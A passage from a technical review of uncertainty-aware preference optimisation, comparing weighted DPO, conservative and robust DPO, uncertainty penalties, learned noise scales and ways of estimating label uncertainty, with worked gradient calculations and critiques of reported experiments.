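A weight of 0.6 shrinks the worked pair's gradient factor from 0.119 to 0.072. It shrinks the factor for a swapped label in the same proportion, so a wrong label's factor is still 7.4 times that of a right one. The weight helps only if it is lower on pairs that are more likely to be mislabelled.

An uncertainty weight affects the trained policy because all pairs share the policy's parameters and training stops early. Multiplying a pair's loss by a positive weight does not move that loss's minimum. For a pair with many judgements, the optimum stays at 2 whatever the weight, and a pair with a single label still has no minimum.

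Suppose a policy is too limited to fit two pairs separately and must give both the same z. On the first pair, 88.1% of judges agree with the label, and on the second they split evenly. With equal weights, the best shared value is z = 0.80. Reducing the second pair's weight from 1 to 0.6 raises the best shared value to 1.04. A policy that could fit the pairs separately would reach z = 2 on the first and z = 0 on the second under any weights.

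Large networks can often fit each training example individually, and the weights then have less influence. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. A language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases behaved similarly. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly disables units during training, did not.

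The shape of the logistic loss helps explain this. For large z, −log σ(z) is close to e^(−z), and 0.6·e^(−z) equals e^(−(z + 0.51)). A weight of 0.6 therefore has about the same effect as adding 0.51 to z, which matters when z is 2 but hardly at all when z is 20. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves the corresponding result for linear models. When the model can separate the data, weights change neither the limit nor the rate of convergence, though well-chosen ones may speed up the earlier steps; when it can't, they determine the solution. A later re-test, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect on image classifiers disappeared with longer training.

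Preference data with one label per pair are probably separable for a large language model, but preference optimisation is usually short. Khorasani and colleagues, whose method appears below, train their main policies for 150 updates of 128 pairs, about half a pass through their larger dataset. Weights should still have an effect that early in training, but its size may depend on when training stops. None of the experiments on how weights lose their effect during training used a preference loss, so it is uncertain how quickly this happens in DPO.

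### When weighting keeps the right answer

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) treats weighted DPO as weighted logistic regression and gives a condition for it to stay consistent: the weight must be independent of the label, given the pair. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the preferences, minimising the weighted loss then recovers the true share of labels favouring each response (Fisher consistency).

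A short calculation shows what happens when the condition fails. Let a share p of judges prefer response A to response B, and let labels for A and B carry weights w_A and w_B. Setting the average gradient to zero gives

optimal z = log(p/(1 − p)) + log(w_A/w_B)

The last term is zero when the weights are equal. If p is 0.881 and labels for B count 0.6 times as much as labels for A, the optimum rises from 2 to 2.51.

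A weight based on the prompt, or on the combined uncertainty of the two responses, satisfies the condition if it is calculated without the label. A weight that falls when a reward model disagrees with the label does not satisfy it. Such a weight moves the optimum towards the reward model's preference, exactly as subtracting an offset of log(w_A/w_B) would. This may be an improvement if the reward model is more reliable than the labels, but it adds new information about which response is better as well as discounting doubtful pairs.

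The weight in TUR-DPO falls as the average uncertainty of the two responses rises, so it treats them symmetrically. Abas and colleagues worry that hard pairs may receive both low weights and more wrong labels. This correlation is across pairs. A weight calculated from the pair alone is fixed for any given pair, so the consistency condition still holds. The correlation matters when the model cannot fit every pair and must fit some at the expense of others.

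They also bound the bias, measured as the difference between the weighted and unweighted estimates. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong and no weight falls below w_min, the bias is at most (1 − w_min)·ε, up to constants that depend on the curvature of the logistic loss. With 10% wrong labels and a minimum weight of 0.5, the bound is 0.05 times those constants. It is zero when every weight is 1, but the wrong labels still bias the unweighted estimate. The result therefore limits how much the weights can harm the estimate but gives no reason to expect them to improve it, and the proof is only a sketch.

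Fisher consistency is also defined relative to the labels that judges actually gave. If a random 10% of labels in the worked example flip, agreement drops from 88.1% to 80.5%. Ordinary and weighted DPO then both reach their optimum at z = 1.42 instead of 2. A weight that does not depend on the label cannot correct this error.

### Assuming that some labels are flipped

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. It is the two-sided soft-label loss with p = 1 − ε for every pair:

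loss = −(1 − ε)·log σ(z) − ε·log σ(−z)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit cDPO to Mitchell (2023) and propose an alternative, robust DPO or rDPO. It subtracts the loss for the reversed label and rescales the result:

loss = (−(1 − ε)·log σ(z) + ε·log σ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε)

They prove that the gradient factors differ from DPO's only by constants:

cDPO factor = σ(−z) − ε

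rDPO factor = σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, cDPO subtracts 0.1 from the worked pair's factor of 0.119, leaving 0.019. rDPO adds 0.125, which gives 0.244.

The adjustments have opposite signs because the losses have different purposes. cDPO limits confidence in each label. Even with a single label, its loss has a minimum at z = 2.2, where the implied probability of that label is 90%. The worked pair is already close to that point, so its gradient is small. The cDPO loss also equals the average DPO loss after flipping 10% of clean labels, so using it on data that already contain flipped labels in effect adds more noise.

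rDPO starts from noisy labels and reconstructs the average loss that clean ones would have given. Wrong labels cancel part of the signal from right ones, so rDPO enlarges every push to compensate. Suppose the clean label always favours the chosen response, but 10% of the recorded labels are flipped. A correct label pushes z up by 0.244 and a flipped one pushes it down by 1.006. The average is 0.9 × 0.244 − 0.1 × 1.006 = 0.119, the same as DPO's push on clean labels. For DPO with the noisy labels the average is 0.019, and for cDPO it is −0.061, so cDPO would on average push this pair's margin down.

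The optimal z shows the same pattern. If true agreement is 88.1% and random label flips reduce observed agreement to 80.5%, rDPO recovers the correct z of 2, while DPO gives 1.42 and cDPO gives 1.07.

The correction is valid only on average, and rDPO makes a larger update than DPO on a pair with a wrong label. With one label per pair, its factor never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), so training keeps pushing the margin up. The loss on the worked pair is −0.123 and falls without limit as the margin grows, whereas DPO's loss never goes below zero. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded policy parameters in their proofs, which rules out unbounded margins. They calculate that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

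A third option is to maximise the probability of the recorded label directly:

loss = −log((1 − ε)·σ(z) + ε·σ(−z))

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average of this loss differs from the clean DPO loss. If ε is correct, the loss is still minimised in the right place, which is also where rDPO is minimised. On the worked pair, its factor is 0.104 for a correct label and 0.430 for a swapped one, where DPO's is 0.881, about twice as large. Unlike in cDPO and rDPO, the factor eventually shrinks towards zero as the policy disagrees more strongly with a label, because a mistake becomes the more likely explanation.

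All three losses require a value for ε. The theory assumes it is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. Because ε is a single rate for the whole dataset, these losses can allow for wrong labels without information about which ones are wrong.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset, often lowers the estimated reward of anything the data say little about. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this pessimism to DPO. Let u(x, y) be the uncertainty of a response's reward. The objective becomes the average, over responses drawn from π, of

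r(x, y) − u(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))

The same steps as in the derivation of DPO give the optimal policy:

π∗(y|x) = πref(y|x)·exp((r(x, y) − u(x, y))/β) / Z(x)

Solving for r and placing the result in the Bradley–Terry formula gives

loss = −log σ(z + Δu), where Δu = u(x, chosen) − u(x, rejected)

This is an added offset, so the penalty amounts to replacing the reference policy with one that gives uncertain responses less probability.

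If the chosen response of the worked pair has an uncertainty of 1 and the rejected response 0.5, the gradient factor falls to 0.076 and the optimal z for a true reward gap of 2 falls to 1.5. Swapping the two uncertainties raises the factor to 0.182 and the optimum to 2.5. If both responses are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel, however large they are. The net penalty depends on which response is more uncertain, so it can have little or no effect on a pair even when both reward estimates are highly uncertain.

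Houliston and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the cancellation. The first adds the sum of the uncertainties inside σ, which cuts the worked pair's factor to 0.029. The second, their main method, is an energy factor that multiplies the reward in the objective by e^(−u/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss then multiplies each response's implicit reward by k = e^(u/τ).

If both responses have k = 1.3, the value inside σ is 1.3z, so a true gap of 2 requires a z of only 1.54. The gradient is also multiplied by 1.3. At the start of training, when z is 0, the factor is 0.65 instead of 0.5, so uncertain pairs get larger updates than in ordinary DPO. Their updates become smaller than in ordinary DPO only after z passes about 1.1. On the worked pair, the factor is 0.090.

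The derivation of the energy factor also requires an approximation that DPO avoids. The two β log Z(x) terms now have different multipliers and no longer cancel, so Houliston and colleagues drop them by assuming that Z(x) is close to 1. But Z(x) depends on the absolute level of the reward, which comparisons cannot determine. The level also affects the penalty. Multiplying by e^(−u/τ) lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one towards zero, which makes an uncertain response with a negative reward more attractive.

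The experiments used five GPT-2 reward models, each trained on a different 90% of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Uncertainty was measured by the spread of the five scores. The ensemble picked the preferred response in about two thirds of test pairs. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. Each penalty was tested at three strengths.

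| Method | Mean reward, 500 test prompts | Mean reward, 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Subtracted penalty | −0.015 to 0.021 | −0.300 to −0.086 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.028 to 0.042 | −0.559 to −0.289 |
| Energy factor | 0.056 to 0.099 | −0.222 to −0.069 |

The standard errors are between 0.011 and 0.015. The energy factor beat DPO at every strength on both sets, while the subtracted penalty made little difference on the full set. Adding the sum of the uncertainties reduces the influence of uncertain pairs most directly, but it did worse than DPO on the most uncertain prompts.

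The rewards are weak evidence of better answers, because the ensemble that supplied the uncertainties also graded the responses. When asked which herbs cure cancer, one policy listed supposed supplements, including "Lampshade", and the ensemble scored the answer 3.125. The dataset's chosen answer, which warned against treating cancer with herbs, scored 0.648. The experiment shows that the choice of penalty affects what a small model learns, but determining whether its answers improved would require a separate judge.

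### Dividing the margin by a noise scale

Judges may be more erratic on some prompts than on others. A version of the Bradley–Terry model allows for this by dividing the reward gap by a noise scale q(x):

P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/q(x))

A gap of 2 produces 88% agreement at q = 1 and 73% at q = 2. The corresponding DPO loss is −log σ(z/q), and its gradient factor is σ(−z/q)/q. At q = 2, this factor is 0.25 when z = 0, half that of standard DPO (q = 1), but it decreases more slowly as z grows. It exceeds standard DPO's factor once z passes about 1.8, and on the worked pair it is 0.134 compared with 0.119.

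An uncertainty weight also changes the optimum. If 88.1% of judges agree despite a noise scale of 2, the reward gap must be 4, so the policy needs twice the margin it would need at a noise scale of 1. Each prompt therefore has its own effective KL coefficient, β/q, where q is the noise scale. The KL penalty is weaker on prompts with noisier judgements, so the policy can move further from the reference there.

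The energy factor has the opposite effect. When both responses are equally uncertain, multiplying the margin by 1.3 is the same as dividing it by a noise scale of 0.77. Under pessimism, uncertainty reduces the target gap, whereas a noise scale increases it, on the assumption that erratic judgements make the gap look smaller than it is. Two losses described as accounting for uncertainty can therefore train the policy in opposite directions on the same pair.

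Some methods combine a scale with a weight. Khorasani and colleagues describe Ada-DPO, which divides the margin by a scale q and multiplies the loss by q. Multiplying by q cancels the 1/q in the gradient, so a scale of 2 would give the worked pair a factor of 0.269.

Their own method, uncertainty-normalised margin DPO (UNM-DPO), combines a scale with a subtracted offset. The offset m comes from the annotator's stated strength of preference, from 1 to 3. There are two places to put it:

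advantage-only: loss = −log σ(z/q − m)

whole-residual: loss = −log σ((z − m)/q)

On the worked pair, with q = 2 and m = 1, the value inside σ is 0 in the advantage-only loss and 0.5 in the whole-residual loss, and the factors are 0.25 and 0.189 respectively. The value inside σ is positive when z exceeds q·m = 2 in the advantage-only loss, or m = 1 in the whole-residual loss. A larger q therefore raises the threshold in the advantage-only loss. In the whole-residual loss, it does not change the threshold but makes the loss less sensitive to z's distance from it.

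### Learning the scale from sparse comparisons

A single comparison is not enough to determine a prompt's scale. Suppose the value inside σ is known to be 0.5 and the offset is 1. The reward gap could be 2 with a scale of 2, or 1.5 with a scale of 1. A second comparison of the same responses with an offset of 2 would determine the scale q, because the two values inside σ would differ by 1/q whatever the reward gap. Real labels record only the winner and a rough strength of preference, so these values are not available in practice.

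Few prompts have the comparisons needed to identify the scale. In the HelpSteer3 training data that Khorasani and colleagues used, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one distinct pair of responses. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, only 12 prompts meet the mathematical condition for identifying the scale. No prompts in HelpSteer2 meet it.

They therefore estimate the scale by pooling information across prompts, in four steps:

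1. Split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies, each on four of the groups, using the offset but no scale.
2. Calculate z for each pair with the pilot that did not train on its prompt.
3. Fit a small network that predicts q from features of the prompt, using the whole-residual loss on these values of z. The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.
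4. Freeze the network and train the final policy with its scales.

Fitting pushes the scale up where the pilot's z is below the annotator's offset and down where z is above it. A large q may therefore reflect noisy judgements, a hard task or a poor pilot. In an earlier version, Khorasani and colleagues trained the scale and policy together without fixing the average scale, and most values of z were below the offset. The scales ended up close to the upper limit of 2, with a mean of 1.99, so they barely differed between prompts.

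Response length can also distort the scale, because z sums log-probabilities over tokens. Khorasani and colleagues construct a case in which two prompts have pairs with the same offset and margin per token, but the prompt whose responses vary more in length receives the larger scale. A variant of the whole-residual method, ULNM-DPO-WR, removes this effect by dividing each response's log-ratio by its token count, both when fitting the scale and when training the policy.

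### Separating the scale from length normalisation

The main tests compared policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a DPO policy trained from the same model. The Skywork reward model scored their answers to two separate sets of HelpSteer3 prompts.

| Method | Win rate over DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate over DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Offset, no scale | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Offset and scale, advantage-only | 54.50% | 53.31% |
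| Offset and scale, whole-residual | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| Offset and length normalisation, no scale | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Offset, length normalisation and scale (ULNM-DPO-WR) | 68.00% | 65.31% |

Without length normalisation, the learned scale raises the win rate by about one percentage point in the whole-residual version and lowers it in the advantage-only version. With length normalisation, it raises the win rate by 6.0 points on the smaller set and 8.8 on the larger. In a direct comparison on the 800 prompts, the length-normalised policy with a learned scale beat the length-normalised policy without one 57.69% of the time (95% interval 54.31% to 61.00%).

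The difference also appeared on AlpacaEval, where another judge, GPT-4.1, compared each policy's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.62% with the learned scale, 17.83% without it and 16.39% for DPO. The policy with the learned scale also wrote shorter responses than the other two, so its higher win rate seems more likely to come from better answers than from longer ones.

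How much the scale alone helps depends on the model. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model and no length normalisation, the whole-residual method won 55.88% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts, against 50.62% for the offset without a scale. The larger model gained less, possibly in part because its whole-residual policy used a scale from the smaller model's pilots. The main results come from a single training seed, and the intervals account only for the choice of test prompts. Training five pilots also adds considerable computation, so methods with the same number of final updates do not use the same amount of computation.

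Whether the scale helps by measuring uncertainty is less clear. In another experiment with the smaller model, Khorasani and colleagues trained networks to predict how widely annotators' ratings of a pair varied, then used the predictions as scales. On held-out prompts, the predictions from prompt features had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation. The resulting whole-residual policy still beat DPO 54.44% of the time on the 800 prompts, close to the main method's 55.88%, which an accurate measure of annotator disagreement cannot explain.

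## How can uncertainty be measured from outside the model being trained?

A loss that gives less weight to uncertain preference pairs needs an uncertainty estimate for each pair. The policy's own margins are a risky source, because a policy that has learned a wrong label shows a large margin and so appears certain. Researchers have therefore estimated uncertainty using other models or a set of trusted comparisons.

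| Signal | What one computes | Uncertainty captured | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model ensemble | Variance of several models' scores | Epistemic | Several reward models, or several output layers on one |
| Last-layer embeddings | Distance of a response from the reward model's training data | Epistemic | One matrix inverse, then a matrix product per response |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread of predictions when random units are off | Epistemic | About ten forward passes per pair |
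| Weaker model's confidence | Gap between its scores for the two responses | Both kinds, mixed | One small model |
| Bilevel optimisation | Weights that lower the loss on trusted comparisons | Neither directly | A second copy of the model and a clean validation set |

### What a reward model has not learned

Reward models trained on the same data can disagree widely. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then added nine output layers, froze the network underneath and trained all ten. On each of four test sets from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the ten scores for a chosen response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is as large as the reward gap in the worked pair. The score gap between chosen and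 rejected responses also varied substantially across the layers, so the layers differed by more than constant offsets.

Sharing one network among the ten members saves memory and training time. Ten complete models would fill about 90 GB, but the shared version takes 9.34 GB. Training the output layers took seven hours, compared with 51 for the original model. Banerjee and colleagues call the members independently trained, but all ten use the same features and learn from the same batches. Logistic regression on fixed features should eventually make the members converge, so much of their disagreement probably comes from random starting values that half an epoch of training did not erase. Houliston and colleagues' five separately trained reward models were more independent.

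Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty on each response in PPO by the variance. They trained 80 GPT-2 policies with this change and 80 without it. The share that scored below the starting policy was 29% without the change and 5% with it, while the average reward was nearly the same. However, the change strengthens the penalty wherever the variance exceeds 1, and they did not compare it with an equally strong uniform penalty. They also did not test whether high variance coincides with wrong labels.

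A year earlier, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, had derived an uncertainty from a single reward model. Such a model turns the prompt and response into a vector e, the last-layer embedding, and calculates the reward as a weighted sum of its entries. Their uncertainty is

U = b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum of eeᵀ over the reward model's training responses

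Here b sets the scale and λ keeps M invertible. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, λ were 1, and 99 training responses all lay at (1, 0). A new response at (1, 0) would have an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one at (0, 1) would have an uncertainty of b. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network. The method takes little compute, because one can compute M⁻¹ once and reuse it for every response.

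To validate the embedding-based uncertainty U, Zhang, Ton and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its labels. They then ran PPO against the smaller model. U rose as the smaller model's scores diverged from the true reward, both on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Disagreement within an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this error less well. On the summaries, it did not rise steadily with the error, even with five members. They also tested each signal as a penalty on the reward in PPO. GPT-4 and human labellers together preferred the embedding version to the ensemble version by 64% to 26% on summaries and 39.5% to 31% on dialogues.

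These tests concern new responses that a policy drifts towards during reinforcement learning. A fixed preference dataset is a harder case, because U is the same whichever response in a pair is labelled "chosen". If the reward model was trained on the same pairs, they are also all included in M, which tends to make their uncertainty low.

### Doubt about labels that a model supplied

Uncertainty-enhanced preference optimisation (UPO), by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, deals with labels that a reward model produced. In each round, the policy writes at least four responses to a new prompt and the reward model ranks them, which gives new pairs. A separate classifier, the estimator, takes the prompt with both responses and predicts whether the ranking is right. It runs ten times with dropout switched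 on, so each pass uses a different random part of the network. The uncertainty is

I = H(average p) − average H(p), where H(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

Some examples show what this quantity picks up:

| Ten predictions that the label is right | I |
|---|---|
| All 0.95 | 0 |
| Five 0.95, five 0.05 | 0.49 |
| All 0.5 | 0 |
| All 0.05 | 0 |

The subtraction removes aleatoric uncertainty, so a pair counts as certain if every pass gives its label a probability of about one half, or if every pass gives its label a low probability. UPO selects pairs with a probability proportional to 1 − I, and that formula would treat both kinds of pair as reliable.

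The selected pairs then enter a two-sided loss like that of conservative DPO, but each pair has its own flip weight α. The published formula is α = 1/(P + 1), where P is the pair's selection probability. Since P cannot exceed 1, α never falls below 0.5, and the loss would favour the reversed label on almost every pair. The reported gains suggest that the experiments used a different formula.

UPO, starting from the instruction-tuned model Zephyr-7B, reached a win rate of 13.04% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.12% for DPO. The win rate was 10.84% without the estimator and 12.70% with the estimator but no flip weight, so most of the estimator's benefit came from choosing pairs. The gains on mathematics were small, with a step-by-step version of UPO scoring 56.3% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 55.8% for the matching DPO method.

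Wang and colleagues also checked the selected labels on three sets of 200 pairs in which the better response was known. They report that uncertainty-based selection reduced the noise rate by more than 20%, 10% and 3%. The comparisons are apparently with random selection, pairing the top-scoring response with a random worse one, and choosing the pair with the largest reward gap, respectively. If so, selecting by reward gap alone removes nearly as much noise as using the estimator, without an extra model.

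Confidence-weighted preference optimisation (CW-PO) relies on such a gap. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model as a reward model on the human-labelled part of a dataset. It then labels the remaining pairs, and each pair's DPO loss gets the weight

w = 2p − 1, where p = σ(the small model's score gap)

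A gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.24, a gap of 2 gives 0.76, and a gap of 4 gives 0.96. At the start of training, when the relative margin is zero, CW-PO, geometric averaging and the two-sided soft-label loss give a pair the same gradient factor, (2p − 1)/2. The factors later differ because only the soft-label loss has a minimum.

The annotator models have 125 million or 500 million parameters and took about 40 minutes to train. They agreed with human labels on 63–69% of pairs. A small gap can come from either kind of uncertainty, and the weight is the same in both cases.

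The paper's most striking claim is that CW-PO with 20% of the human labels beats DPO with all of them. The measure is the percentage of test prompts on which a reward model prefers the trained policy's response to that of the SFT model. The scores were 70.3% and 69.7%, each from a single run. In the main experiments, scores often varied by two or three points between thirds of the test set, so this difference could easily be chance. The 69.7% also equals the average of two separate results, for harmlessness and helpfulness. The evidence for 30% of the labels is broader:

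| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, CW-PO | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, CW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| Helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| Both combined | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-PO wins seven of the eight comparisons, all except the one using the smaller model on the combined data. But the SFT models were trained on the responses the annotator had chosen, whether that annotator was a human or a machine. If each policy was compared with its own SFT model, the policies trained on human labels may have had a stronger baseline to beat.

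### Weights learned from trusted comparisons

Bilevel optimisation learns weights from their effect on validation loss, so it does not need to assume that uncertainty is correlated with label quality. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an inner problem to train a reward model on weighted data and an outer problem to adjust the weights to reduce the loss on trusted examples. A penalty keeps the weights near their starting values.

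Finding the best weights for the data sources exactly would require retraining the reward model after every change of weights. DORM instead trains two copies of the model side by side, one on the weighted training data and the other on that data plus trusted validation data. If the second copy does worse than the first on some source, that source conflicts with the validation data, and DORM lowers its weight.

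The main experiments used a 12-billion-parameter reward model and 50,000 training examples from five datasets, with one weight per dataset rather than per pair. The weight of the human-annotated HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while that of OffsetBias, which is meant to correct judges' biases, fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 85.3% with ordinary training, 86.4% with the starting weights alone, 89.1% with bilevel optimisation alone and 90.2% with both. Ordinary training also included the validation examples, so the data were the same. Bilevel optimisation lengthened an epoch from 2.4 hours to 3.5. The weights affect DPO only through the labels the reward model assigns. A Mistral-7B policy trained on those labels beat one trained on the ordinary reward model's labels 61.2% of the time, according to a third reward model.

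Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also randomly flipped labels in a smaller reward model's training data. DORM's lead over ordinary training grew from 2.7 points with no flips to 3.6 with 10,000 flips. If the flips were spread evenly across the datasets, DORM could not have singled them out by weighting whole datasets, and the clean validation examples are a more likely reason for the lead.

### Does uncertainty predict a wrong label?

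UPO and CW-PO give uncertain pairs less influence, but DORM's starting weights give uncertain examples more. They are

w = exp(u − γq)

where u is the variance of the predicted rating over dropout passes, q measures how far the average prediction is from the label, and γ sets the balance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the model has most to learn where it is uncertain, and that a confident prediction contradicting the label is the better sign of a mistake.

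One experiment compared 1,000 hard examples, whose two responses had similar human ratings, with 1,000 examples whose ratings had been corrupted with random noise. The hard examples had higher average uncertainty (0.23 against 0.14) but lower average disagreement (0.34 against 0.62). With γ = 1, these averages give weights of 0.90 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the corrupted ones. Disagreement accounts for three quarters of the difference in the exponent. Discounting by uncertainty alone would have penalised the hard examples more than the corrupted ones.

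The test somewhat understates how well uncertainty predicts real label errors. Dropout variance does not depend on the label, so corrupting a label afterwards cannot change it. But real mistakes are more common when the two responses are close in quality. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, 45% of single labels contradict the majority at a reward gap of 0.2, compared with 12% at a gap of 2. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore predicts label errors, provided the reward model has estimated the gap correctly.

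Epistemic uncertainty has no such direct link to human labels. A reward model trained on little chemistry may score chemistry answers erratically, but a chemist's labels for those answers could still be correct and unusually useful. When the reward model supplies the labels, its lack of training data does lead to labelling errors. Giving uncertain pairs less weight is therefore easier to justify in UPO and CW-PO than on a human-labelled dataset.

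Low uncertainty can also be misleading, because ensemble members may share an error. Suppose each member's score is the true reward plus a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 and an individual error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The members' scores spread by about 0.5, but their average is typically wrong by about 2. Adding members does not reveal the shared error. Banerjee and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that scores are centred on the true reward. A shared error would explain why more members did not help on the Reddit summaries, although Zhang, Ton and colleagues suggest only that the small models learned the preferences poorly. It might also explain why Fisch and colleagues gained nothing from a family of checkpoints from one training run.

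A weak annotator also passes its errors on to the strong model. Afzali and colleagues added deliberately mislabelled harmful examples to the annotator's training data. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the strong model's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with CW-PO, and from 70.1% to 62.2% with an earlier method that uses weak labels without weighting them. The score fell less with CW-PO, but the annotator itself increasingly preferred harmful responses.

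The annotator also failed on new kinds of text. When it labelled responses that the policy generated during training, CW-PO scored 55.1% on the combined dialogues, against 85.3% for DPO with a ready-made reward model of about the same size. Afzali and colleagues describe the confidence score as well calibrated, but they show only that it lies between 0 and 1. A calibrated annotator would agree with people on 90% of the pairs where p is 0.9. In one of their examples, the annotator chose between two useless replies about avoiding taxes with a weight of 0.9999, but the human label favoured the other reply.

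### Filtering pairs out or weighting them down

A filter gives each label a weight of either 0 or 1, and whether that is too crude depends on how often the discarded labels are wrong. Suppose many labels bear on one question, such as whether people prefer shorter answers, and their errors are independent. The best way to combine them is to give a label with error rate ε a weight of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for an error rate of 10%, 0.62 for 35%, and 0 for 50%. A label with a 35% error rate should therefore have over a quarter of the influence of one with a 10% error rate, so a filter that discards it loses useful information.

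CW-PO's weight behaves similarly. If p is calibrated, the weight is 0.8 and 0.3 for the first two error rates. Afzali and colleagues also tried p itself as the weight, but p never falls below 0.5, so pairs with a 50/50 preference still influence training. With this weight, the Qwen models' average score fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

The advantage of filtering is that a removed pair contributes nothing however long training lasts, whereas the influence of a low weight can fade over a long training run.

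In Afzali and colleagues' comparison, training on only the most confident 30% of pairs gave an average score of 68.5% over six settings, while weighting all pairs with CW-PO gave 72.3%. One setting accounts for more than half of that lead. Every policy also trained for five epochs, so the filtered ones took fewer than a third as many steps. More troubling, the filtering and CW-PO scores come from separate experiments whose baselines differ. On the combined dialogues, policies trained on human labels scored 64.4% and 61.8% in the filtering experiment but 71.5% and 71.1% in the CW-PO experiment, after what appears to be the same training. Those differences are larger than weighting's lead over filtering on the same data, so the comparison does not settle which method is better.

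The supply of pairs also matters. UPO can generate more whenever it needs them, so replacing discarded pairs takes little beyond computation. Human labels are expensive, and a strict filter may leave too few of them or remove the close comparisons from which a model learns fine distinctions. In DORM's test, a filter on dropout variance would have tended to remove hard examples before mislabelled ones.

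## What happens when reward, uncertainty weight and reference are combined?

TUR-DPO (topology- and uncertainty-aware DPO) combines a learned reward, an uncertainty weight and a reference policy in a single loss. Abas and colleagues, who presented it at ICML 2026, were concerned that a preference label records which answer won but not whether the reasoning behind it was sound. TUR-DPO scored higher than DPO on all six of their tasks. However, the sign of the reward term in the published loss should make the policy learn less of what the reward measures, and the experiments do not explain why the method works anyway.

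### From an answer to a graph

A language model uses a fixed prompt template to break each response into sub-claims and draw an arrow from each claim to the claims it supports. For a problem in which someone takes two pens from three boxes of four, the graph might run from "there are 12 pens" to "10 pens remain" to the final answer. A program merges claims that paraphrase each other, deletes arrows from a claim to itself and cuts circular chains.

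Two scores summarise the result. The semantic score measures how faithful the claims are to the facts. The topology score combines how completely chains of support lead to the answer, the number of circular arguments and unconnected claims, whether claims contradict each other, and the size of the graph.

The uncertainty of a response also has two parts:

u(G) = λ_epi·u_epi + λ_ale·u_ale

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the model generates the graph three times with small changes to the prompt or sampling temperature. The more the topology score and the paths through the graph vary, the higher the uncertainty. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, a verifier model gives each claim a probability of being correct, and the uncertainty is highest when these probabilities are near one half.

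The two names are only roughly accurate. Variation between graphs shows that the extraction is unstable, which may have little to do with what people prefer. A verifier's probability of one half may result from the verifier's limitations rather than real ambiguity. Neither part directly measures whether the annotator picked the wrong response.

### How strongly the weight discounts a pair

The pair's uncertainty ū is the average over its two responses, and the weight is

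w = clip(1.2/(1 + ū), 0.05, 1)

where "clip" replaces values below 0.05 with 0.05 and values above 1 with 1. An uncertainty of 0.2 gives a weight of 1, an uncertainty of 1 gives 0.6, and an uncertainty of 3 gives 0.3. The discount is therefore gentle, and every pair with an uncertainty of 0.2 or less counts in full.

The floor of 0.05 takes effect only when the uncertainty reaches 23. The entropy of a yes-or-no probability cannot exceed 0.69, so ū could reach 23 only if the coefficients λ_epi and λ_ale were very large. Abas and colleagues report median weights of about 0.7, which correspond to an uncertainty of about 0.7. The floor does affect their bound on the bias from weighting. With 10% wrong labels, a floor of 0.05 makes the bound 0.095, up to constants, which is nearly as large as the fraction of wrong labels.

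### The complete loss

The shaped reward combines the scores and the uncertainty:

r(x, y, G) = a·f_sem(semantic score) + (1 − a)·f_topo(topology score) − λ·u(G)
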